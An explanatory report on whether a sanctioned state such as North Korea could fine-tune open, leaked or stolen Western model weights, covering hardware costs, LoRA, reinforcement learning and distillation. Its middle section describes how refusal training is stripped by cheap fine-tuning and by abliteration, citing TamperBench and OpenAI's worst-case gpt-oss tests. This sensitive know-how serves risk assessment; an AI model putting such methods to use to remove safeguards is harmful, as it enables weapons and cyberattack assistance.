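# Can states such as North Korea fine-tune language models built on pirated Western weights?

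## What weights are, and what it means to fine-tune someone else's model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text one piece at a time by predicting which piece is likely to come next. A model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who has them and matching software can run the model and train it further, whether or not the developer agrees.

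Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples or tasks. Companies and universities routinely do this with open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download. A sanctioned state such as North Korea could in principle do the same with a Western model, including one it had no right to hold. It might not do it well, because it would lack the developer's data, tests and staff. But it would avoid most of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch, which is hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts.

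### How a model gets its weights, and how an outsider changes them

In *DPRK-BERT* (2021), Jeon and Akdemir of the University of Tokyo did something like this on a very small scale. They took KR-BERT, a freely available South Korean model, and trained it further on articles from *Rodong Sinmun*, the North Korean ruling party's newspaper. Written Korean now differs somewhat between the two countries. "Labour" is 로동 in the North and 노동 in the South, the spacing rules differ, and the North has political vocabulary with no southern counterpart. DPRK-BERT fills in hidden words and is not a chatbot. Its published dimensions imply roughly 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

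KR-BERT's weights started out as random numbers. Its developers had it guess missing words in a large body of South Korean text, and after each round of guesses the training software adjusted the weights to make the right words slightly more likely. This first and most expensive stage is called pretraining. Current chatbots are pretrained in a similar way, except that they predict the next piece of text. Pretraining the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Jeon and Akdemir could not have started from random weights, because their newspaper collection held about 471,000 sentences, too few to teach a model Korean from nothing. Instead, they started with KR-BERT's weights and continued the same word-guessing training on the North Korean text.

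A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, which covers all the training after that point, turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model was trained on, describes the usual recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Suppose a ministry in Pyongyang wanted a modern chatbot to draft documents in the official northern style:

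- For supervised fine-tuning, its staff would write requests together with good answers, and train the model to reproduce answers of that kind.
- For preference training, they would collect pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The older method trains a second model to predict people's rankings and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and simply makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview written for engineers, notes that this also removes the work of generating fresh answers during training, a saving that would matter to anyone short of chips.
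- For reinforcement learning, the model would attempt tasks and receive a reward for success. This works best where a machine can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. An outsider who can only do crude post-training therefore misses a good part of what makes a current model good.

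Updating every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The two thin grids hold only about 65,000 numbers. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported training up to 10,000 times fewer numbers on GPT-3, with quality as good as or better than full fine-tuning on the models tested. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits instead of 16, the weights take up a quarter of the space, usually with some loss of accuracy. Engineers often combine the two methods, which makes fine-tuning possible on modest hardware.

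Running the finished model is called inference. The ministry would train the model once, but it would need machines for inference as long as anyone used the chatbot.

North Korea might not need to train a model at all. *North or South?* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on questions about North Korea, with defectors helping to check the material. Northern wording was a minor obstacle. On science and mathematics questions, the models averaged 40% in southern Korean and 38% in northern. Lack of knowledge was the larger problem. On questions drawn from northern textbooks, dictionaries and legal texts, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 42%, and for 141 of the 382 questions no model gave a correct answer. Scoring was strict, and giving credit for the right idea in the wrong words raises GPT-5.5's score to 57%. The tests kept the models' step-by-step reasoning to a minimum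 and gave them no documents to consult. A ministry would presumably allow more reasoning and let the model look up passages in the ministry's archive before answering. This lookup technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is more useful for changing how a model behaves, such as its style, its refusals or its skill at a particular kind of task.

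### Four routes to a foreign model's abilities

"Pirated" weights here are weights held or used without the developer's permission, whether they were stolen, leaked, or used in breach of a licence or sanctions. The word fits some of these cases much better than others.

| Route | What the state ends up with | Does "pirated" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Files that the developer published | Only where the use breaks a licence or sanctions |
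| Picking up a leak | Files that the developer meant to restrict | Yes, even if the state itself broke in nowhere |
| Stealing closed weights | Files that the developer keeps to itself | Yes, in the ordinary sense |
| Distillation | Its own model, trained on another model's answers | Not for weights, since none change hands |

Downloading is by far the easiest way to get weights. The Western models available include Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the supply is still growing. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a new entrant backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. Some releases carry conditions, such as Llama's licence, which restricts what users may do, but a licence is not much of a barrier to a government that no Western court can reach. Developers also can't take a release back, because hosting sites can delete their own copies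 but not the ones that people have already saved.

The best open-weight models, which are free, are also close behind the best closed ones. Since January 2026 they have trailed by four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The top open-weight model on that measure is Chinese, GLM-5.3 from the company Z.ai, so a state looking for the strongest free model for hacking has no particular reason to pick a Western one.

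A state can do much the same things with leaked weights as with stolen ones. Stealing them takes more effort but probably gets the state a newer model, since it can choose its target instead of relying on what happens to leak. As of December 2025, no theft of closed weights had been publicly confirmed.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when a rival does it against the terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies. The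 copy gains some of the original's abilities and, in Anthropic's view, is unlikely to keep its safeguards. But a distiller still needs its own model to train. A state that cannot pretrain one would most likely have to download one, as in the first route.

### What a weights file does not contain

RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in a 2024 study of weight security that to abuse a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run it and its architecture, meaning the plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief might even be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A holder of stolen weights may also have to reconstruct the code that runs the model, whereas for an open-weight model that code normally comes with the download or is freely available.

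That is enough to run a model as it stands. Improving the model takes more, and most of what the developer used to improve it does not come with the weights.

Even open releases usually leave out the training data and code, though some do include them. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) says the company's Nemotron family comes with datasets and recipes. The data matters because new training can damage old abilities. *Large Language Models* reports that developers have found that preference training lowers a model's scores on some unrelated tests, and that mixing pretraining data back in reduces the drop. An outsider without the original data has to find a substitute to mix in.

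The weights also come without the developer's tests. The developer alternates post-training with testing until the model meets its specification. An outsider can use public benchmarks and write tests for the one job it cares about, but it has no comparable way to notice that fine-tuning has broken something else.

A model's weights do not include the software around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content filters. Agents also depend on additional software for planning and using tools, so a holder of the weights who wants an agent has to build that software or find it elsewhere. Someone with bad intentions partly benefits, because the filters, usage monitoring and account bans are missing too. The weights contain only the safeguards trained into them, mainly the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and Bengio and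 colleagues note that further training can undo those.

The holder also inherits the model's gaps. KR-BERT's vocabulary had no entry for 52 syllables that occur in *Rodong Sinmun*, so any word containing one of them, including the northern name for Germany, reached the model as "unknown". A Korean speaker had to list substitutes by hand. The repair was small, but noticing that it was needed took knowledge of both the software and northern Korean.

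### Three standards of success

"Can North Korea fine-tune a Western model?" sounds like a yes-or-no question. The answer depends on what counts as success, and DPRK-BERT shows why.

The lowest standard is that the model is *altered*, meaning it behaves differently after training. Almost any completed training run meets this standard. It takes the weights, suitable hardware and someone who can follow published instructions. Altering the model is enough for some purposes, such as when a malicious user wants it to stop refusing harmful requests.

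A *useful* model does a chosen job better than the original did. DPRK-BERT meets this standard. It correctly predicted 82% of hidden words in newspaper text held back from training, compared with 54% for the original, KR-BERT. Accuracy also rose from 60% to 77% on the leaders' New Year addresses, which were not in the training material. To meet this standard, a state needs good examples of the job and a reliable way to measure performance, and it might well succeed at one job and fail at the next.

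*Developer-grade* means that the result matches the developer's own post-training, across the whole range of things people ask of a model. DPRK-BERT fell well short of anything comparable. On southern Korean, which KR-BERT had handled with 51% accuracy, it dropped to 26%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Jeon and Akdemir also trained a version with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In simplified form, the training software minimised

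*prediction error* + λ × *distance from the original model's internal representations*,

where λ sets how much the drift counts. With λ at 0.3 the model scored 70% on the northern newspaper and 45% on southern text. The penalty recovered most of what had been lost, and cost nearly half of what had been gained. Modern models are far larger and the methods have improved, so the numbers do not carry over. The trade-off might, and an outsider who tests only the northern half would never see it.

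None of these standards measures uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A retrained model can outperform the original model and still offer no uplift if a newer free model does the task better without retraining.

Each standard needs different kinds of evidence, which determines the order of this report. Hardware and money come first because they limit who can alter a model at all. The report then covers experiments by outsiders on models they had not built, which show how useful the results can be, and measurements of reliability, which show what such training tends to break. Cases of leaked and open Western models in other hands come next. All of this concerns what a state *could* do. North Korea's researchers, chips and foreign training help show whether North Korea could do it, while the systems observers have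 actually seen there are a different and more limited kind of evidence. Weight theft comes after that, because its importance depends on how much a state can already do with a free download. The report ends with the consequences for misuse and national security.

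## How much hardware and money fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning a small open-weight model can cost less than $10 in rented computing time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said it spent about $294,000 turning its base model into the reasoning model R1. The difference comes partly from model size and partly from the kind of training.

Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. Cheap gaming cards have about 8 GB of memory, and the best gaming cards have 32 GB. Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 have 40 or 80 GB and are connected to one another by much faster links. The examples below start from a cheap gaming card because a sanctioned state cannot openly buy data-centre chips.

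### Memory

Running a model takes enough memory for its weights and some working space. Training takes far more, because the software keeps several other numbers for every weight. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, counts them for Adam, the usual method of deciding how far to move each weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, at 16-bit precision.
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
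- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding does not swallow small changes.
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which Adam uses to set the size of the next change.

That makes 16 bytes per weight, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that count. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model therefore takes 128 GB of memory, plus working space.

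LoRA and quantisation remove most of this memory requirement. LoRA freezes the model's original weights, so they need no gradients, averages or precise copies, and quantisation to 4 bits stores each one in half a byte. Only the adapters, which are small added grids of numbers, still need gradients, averages and precise copies. *FinLoRA* (2024), a project on financial language models, measured the total memory for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

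| Weights in the model | Full fine-tuning | Frozen weights at 4 bits | Measured total with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 4 GB | about 8.3 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 35 GB | about 43 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 500 GB | not measured |

The measured totals are higher than the weights alone because the adapters and working space also take up memory, and the working space grows with the length of the training examples. An 8 GB card is therefore just too small for the 8-billion-parameter model in that set-up. Shorter examples need less memory. *ModuLoRA* (2023) reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.2 GB, using one example of at most 128 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) at a time.

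For years, a single data-centre chip has been enough to fine-tune larger models. Dettmers (2023), in *QLoRA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on one A100 in 16 hours, using just under 40 GB of memory. *ModuLoRA* used 2 bits per weight, which cut the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model to 21.8 GB, small enough for a 24 GB gaming card. LoRA without quantisation needed 360 GB for that model.

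Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning, provided that the adapters covered all the layers. It performed worse when the dataset held more information than the adapters could store. A state that wanted to teach a model a whole national archive could exceed that capacity, but one that only wanted to change the model's style or behaviour probably would not.

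### Arithmetic

For each token of training text, each weight takes part in three steps. The first produces the prediction, the second carries the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how the weight itself should change. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so full fine-tuning takes about

*6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

operations. LoRA skips the third step for the frozen weights and adds a little work for the adapters, which brings the 6 down to slightly more than 4.

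Suppose the ministry in Pyongyang trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. That is about the size of Jeon and Akdemir's newspaper collection, if its 471,000 sentences average about 20 tokens each. With the base weights frozen, the run takes 4 × 8 billion × 10 million = 3.2 × 10^17 operations. An old gaming card that sustained 10^13 operations a second would finish in about nine hours.

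That speed may be optimistic for the cheapest cards. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB RTX 4060 at 360 to 628 tokens a second, depending on the settings. By the same formula, that is 2 to 4 × 10^12 operations a second, so one person with one such card could finish the ministry's run in one to two days.

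The largest open-weight models are mostly mixtures of experts, which means their networks contain many separate blocks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for any one token. The amount of computation depends on the 32 billion, so training on 10 million tokens would take about 36 hours at 10^13 operations a second. But all trillion weights have to fit in memory. At 4 bits each they take up 500 GB, which would require 63 cards of 8 GB and leave no room for anything else.

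Spreading one model over 63 cards also creates traffic. Intermediate results have to pass between cards in both directions for every token, and each card sits idle until its input arrives. There is less traffic when each machine can hold a complete copy of the model, because the machines only have to average their gradients once per update. *Placement Semantics* gives the usual formula, in which each of *N* machines sends 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. If eight machines fully fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, each sends 28 GB per update, which takes nearly four minutes on an ordinary one-gigabit office network. LoRA adapters of the size *FinLoRA* used would need about 17 MB, which takes a fraction of a second. *h2oGPT* (2023), an open-source chatbot project, also describes LoRA training as feasible over slow connections.

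Fine-tuning can take far fewer than 63 cards if most of the model is kept in a computer's ordinary memory. Because the model uses only a few experts for each token, the software can leave the experts there for the main processor to handle and use the GPU for the rest. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes running trillion-weight models this way on a single machine. *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*, the developers' notes, extends the method to LoRA training of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model with two to four RTX 4090 gaming cards. The developers adapted models to a dialogue style, a translation tone and medical questions within hours. The 671 billion weights take 1.3 TB of memory at 16 bits, so the method still requires a well-equipped server, but one server is much easier to obtain than a data centre.

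### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers, often 8 to 32 per question, and something has to grade each one. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system from the developer RadixArk, reports that generation takes up most of the running time.

The model also learns little from each attempt. Thinking Machines estimates that an attempt yields about one bit of information, because the model receives only a single score. Supervised training yields roughly one bit per token, so a thousand-token answer provides about a thousand times as much information. R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's two R1 models, made 5.3 million attempts during training.

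In two projects that used both methods, reinforcement learning took far more GPU time than supervised training. *DeepTrans* (2025) trained a translation model with about one GPU-hour of supervised training, on 4,000 examples, and 2,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Half of the 16 GPUs used for reinforcement learning only ran the grader, a copy of the large model DeepSeek-V3. *R2-Write* (2026), on open-ended writing, reports 40 GPU-hours for supervised training and 580 for reinforcement learning. No short program can tell whether an official letter is well written, so the ministry would probably need a second model to grade its document-drafting chatbot, and hardware to run that model.

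*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best-documented figure for large-scale post-training. The work took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, training R1 took 41,000, and preparing the training data took 5,000. The two training runs used 512 chips for a little under 12 days in total.

The $294,000 does not cover the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts that additional cost at about $6 million, and Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports DeepSeek's own estimate of $5.576 million. On those figures, the base model made up roughly 95% of the combined cost, and an outsider who gets the weights gets the base model with them.

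Smaller models now cost very little to train in this way. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepScaleR, an open project from 2025, at 3,800 A100-hours and about $4,500. Chung and Du (2026) estimate in *PocketRL* that six other released 7-billion-parameter models cost between $54 and $1,077 each to train. They trained their own in 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090 gaming card for $4.71, which raised its average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 13% to 43%, about the same as the other six. A 27-billion-parameter model went from 48% to 65% in nine hours on four cards, for about $24.

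Most of the saving comes from using less memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps one copy of the weights for generating answers and others for training. PocketRL uses a single 16-bit copy for both, with four extra bits per weight to carry forward what rounding would otherwise lose. It also compresses the gradients and the Adam optimizer's running averages. Together, these changes cut the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model by 84%. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a 27-billion-parameter model with a single 48 GB card.

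These results come from favourable tasks. PocketRL's questions all had answers that a program could check, its training answers were no longer than 3,000 tokens, and its 7-billion-parameter model started from one that its developers had already specialised in mathematics. Training an agent to do long computer tasks is much more expensive. The RadixArk team trained GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter Chinese model, on coding tasks in a command-line terminal, using 64 of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. A typical training step took 263 seconds. Adam's records and the precise copy of the weights came to 8.9 TB, so the software kept them on disk because they did not fit in GPU memory. A thousand such steps would take three days and about 4,700 GPU-hours. That would cost around $15,000 at the rental price of an older H100, and the newer chips presumably cost more.

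Slow links also hinder full reinforcement learning, because the machines that generate answers normally need a fresh copy of the weights after every training step. *Miles* reports that sending all of Kimi K2 takes almost a minute over data-centre links. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights over a one-gigabit office network would take more than four hours. A team with scattered gaming cards would have to train adapters and send only those.

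### Serving the result

Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active weight, because inference needs only the prediction step. Suppose 1,000 officials each ask the ministry's 8-billion-weight model for 20 1,000-token answers a day. Producing those 20 million tokens takes 3.2 × 10^17 operations a day, as many as the whole training run took.

The real load is heavier than the calculated one. A chip has to read the active weights from memory for each new token, which is efficient only when one read serves many users at once. Each open conversation also takes up memory, and officials tend to ask their questions during the same working hours.

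The main-memory method is poor at serving many users at once. TechNode (2025) reported that an early version could serve only one user at a time, while proper servers handled dozens. It listed a terabyte of memory and one 24 GB graphics card among the requirements. The software has developed since then, but it is still limited by ordinary memory, which is much slower than a GPU's. A few hackers could share a large model at that speed, but a chatbot for a whole government would need either proper servers or a much smaller model.

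Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* that many adapters can share one copy of the base weights, so each additional version of the model costs almost nothing to host. One set of servers could therefore run a drafting assistant, a translator and a coding model.

### Renting instead of owning

A state that cannot import chips can try to rent them abroad. Chung and Du found that rental prices on 25 November 2026 averaged about $0.65 an hour for an RTX 5090 and $3.28 for an H100. At their rates for an A100, the 16-hour run on Llama 2 70B would cost between $16 and $30. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports training 108 adapters for smaller models, of 3 to 8 billion weights, in three to four hours each on one A100. Each adapter cost about $9 on Amazon's cloud with all eight of a machine's GPUs in use,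 and would have cost about $75 with only one in use.

Money is not much of an obstacle for a state at these prices, but getting access to the hardware might be. A customer needs an account, a means of payment and usually a name, so a sanctioned state would have to use an intermediary or a false identity. Renting one gaming card for eight hours looks like a student project, but a provider would probably ask who the customer was if the order were for 512 data-centre chips for 12 days. The provider can also close the account at any time.

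Hosted services such as Fireworks AI's train adapters for a fee per token, so customers do not need to manage any chips. If a service trains only the models it offers, however, a thief cannot use it on a stolen model. The thief would have to rent bare machines and upload the weights, giving the provider a chance to notice them. Uploading an open-weight model is unremarkable, although the training examples still end up on the provider's computers.

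Rented hardware is better suited to training a model than to running it. A LoRA adapter for Llama 3 70B contains about 22 million numbers, or 45 MB at 16 bits, which is small enough to email in two or three parts. A team could train the adapter on a rented machine in another country, take it home and attach it to a separately downloaded copy of the base model. Running a chatbot on rented chips requires a permanent connection to a foreign provider, and renting a single H100 would cost about $29,000 a year. A state could therefore do all its training abroad and still need its own hardware to run the model.

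### What each budget can reach

| Rough computing cost per run | What it pays for | Standard it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | LoRA on 8 to 70 billion weights, or reinforcement learning on a small model with checkable answers | Altered, almost certainly. Useful, if the examples are good |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Many repeated attempts, reinforcement learning with a model as grader, or a short agent run on a very large model | Useful at harder jobs |
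| $300,000 and up | Post-training on the scale of R1 | Developer-grade by early-2025 standards, for a team as capable as DeepSeek's |

The last row probably understates what developer-grade work costs now, because developers have relied more heavily on post-training since R1 came out in January 2025.

Published costs also mostly describe runs that worked. Chung and Du varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Raising it tenfold cut accuracy on one mathematics test from 68% to 52%, and a LoRA run with too high a rate crashed. A beginner can afford dozens of such mistakes at $5 each, but not at $294,000 each. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips, and its published figure of 147,000 H800-hours excludes those trials.

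Some failures are hard to notice. The RadixArk team warns that the text the training software processes can differ slightly from what the model wrote, which corrupts the training without producing an error message. When DeepSeek used a model to grade helpfulness, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so a team that watched only the scores would have thought training was going well.

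Good training examples take labour as well as computing time. R1's supervised stage used about 800,000 samples, and human annotators checked some of the reasoning. An outsider can have another model write examples, as *DeepTrans* did with R1, but someone still has to recognise bad ones. Recognising them in examples for the ministry's documents takes people who know North Korean official style.

Published code can make up for some missing skill. An AI agent run by Chung and Du found PocketRL's main methods and wrote the first version of its code. Chung and Du then tested, restructured and released it. A team in Pyongyang could download that code even if it couldn't have written it, but the team would still have to choose the task, supply the examples and work out why a run had failed.

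## Experiments in which outsiders retrained models they had not built

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Removing those refusals is one of the easiest changes an outsider can make to a model's weights, and researchers have tested it many times. They have run fewer careful experiments on making a model better at something difficult, and the gains have been smaller.

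### Removing refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that ten training examples could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had not published GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, so the researchers retrained it through the company's fine-tuning service. This cost less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the regulation of open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to AI, reports that Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200 in computing time. Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-weight version and called the result BadLlama.

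In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that an attacker could stop most of a model's refusals by editing its weights, without fine-tuning. While the model reads a request, each layer passes on a long list of numbers. Requests that the model refuses shift those numbers in roughly the same direction, and the edit prevents that shift. Engineers call the method abliteration.

Refusals seem no harder to remove from closed models than from open ones. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that they were easy to remove from versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku that customers could fine-tune. A thief who had the weights of a closed model could probably do the same, without a provider monitoring the fine-tuning.

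These early experiments used different models and tests, which makes them hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights through the same nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving more points to answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so LoRA was almost as effective while needing less computing power.

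Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. The ministry in Pyongyang could therefore accidentally weaken its chatbot's refusals while training it to write official letters.

These results depend heavily on the limit on lost knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues dropped that limit and picked the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful, its general-knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A careless attacker can therefore end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost much of its general knowledge.

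Larger models were no harder to change. With 64 examples, Hossain and colleagues brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B to 0.93, each higher than the figure for the 8-billion-weight model from the same family.

For the largest open models, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, warned in July 2026 that abliteration at this scale is uncertain and in many cases degrades the model. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), a study of 24 open models, used abliteration to remove the trillion-weight Kimi K2's refusals for cybersecurity requests alone. *Illusory Safety* reports that fine-tuning removed the refusals from DeepSeek's R1 while preserving the quality of its answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, found that fine-tuning could lower quality but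 abliteration did not. The sources disagree mainly about how much quality an attacker loses, which probably depends on the model and the attacker's skill.

Some of the strongest free models rarely refuse harmful requests, so they need little retraining to remove refusals. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. A state that wants an unrestricted model can avoid most of the work of removing refusals by choosing a Chinese one. That work matters more for gpt-oss or a stolen closed model.

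### Why refusals come off so easily

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, including knowledge its developer does not want it to share. Refusal training, which uses far less data, teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves that knowledge in the weights. An attacker therefore has to reverse only a small change in behavior, which takes few examples.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used harmless facts to show that a model trained to refuse questions can still hold the answers in its weights. Proud and Fram, who work at Reflection, the developer of Beam, trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the retrained models, yes or no, whether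 each was correct. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the retrained models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original Qwen3-8B. An attacker would have gained nothing from this method, because the small model's most common answer was correct about as often.

Skills can survive in the same way. Proud and Fram also edited Qwen3-8B to make it worse at the programming language Perl while leaving its Python and general writing almost intact. In five successful runs, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must have survived the edit.

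If a handful of examples is enough to retrain a model for a task, the model probably had the ability already, because teaching it a new one should take much more retraining.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The most thorough public attempt to add dangerous abilities to an open-weight model came from the model's own developer, which set out to imitate an outside attacker. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. A well-funded state with no frontier laboratory would be in a similar position. *The 2026 Singapore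 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider malicious fine-tuning of this kind.

Refusals were comparatively easy to remove. A further round of reinforcement learning brought the refusal rate close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests.

For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and gave it a web browser to use during training. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it answered questions that the released model refused. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols.

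The retrained model was roughly as good at biology as the better models of the time. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain R1 or the other open models, and doing so could have raised their scores.

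The model's hacking ability improved much less. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, such as breaking a code or finding a flaw in a program. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless the testers gave it hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Web browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in such general skills, and further training aimed at hacking added little. Other methods, such as supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, gained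 at most four percentage points.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the retrained model had not reached the "High" level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it had some interest in a reassuring answer. However, the hacking result is hard to dismiss as a lack of effort because the team used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

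Free models have since become better at hacking without being retrained by outsiders. British and American government testers had an unmodified Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate set of 41 tasks, those models produced the most serious kind of exploit in 20, and Kimi K3 in none. OpenAI used different simulated networks, so its scores are not directly comparable with these. Even so, a state that spent a million dollars retraining gpt-oss for hacking in 2025 would probably have done better to wait for a newer free model.

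### Bringing out an ability and teaching a new one

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time. A model that fails every attempt gets no reward and has little to learn from.

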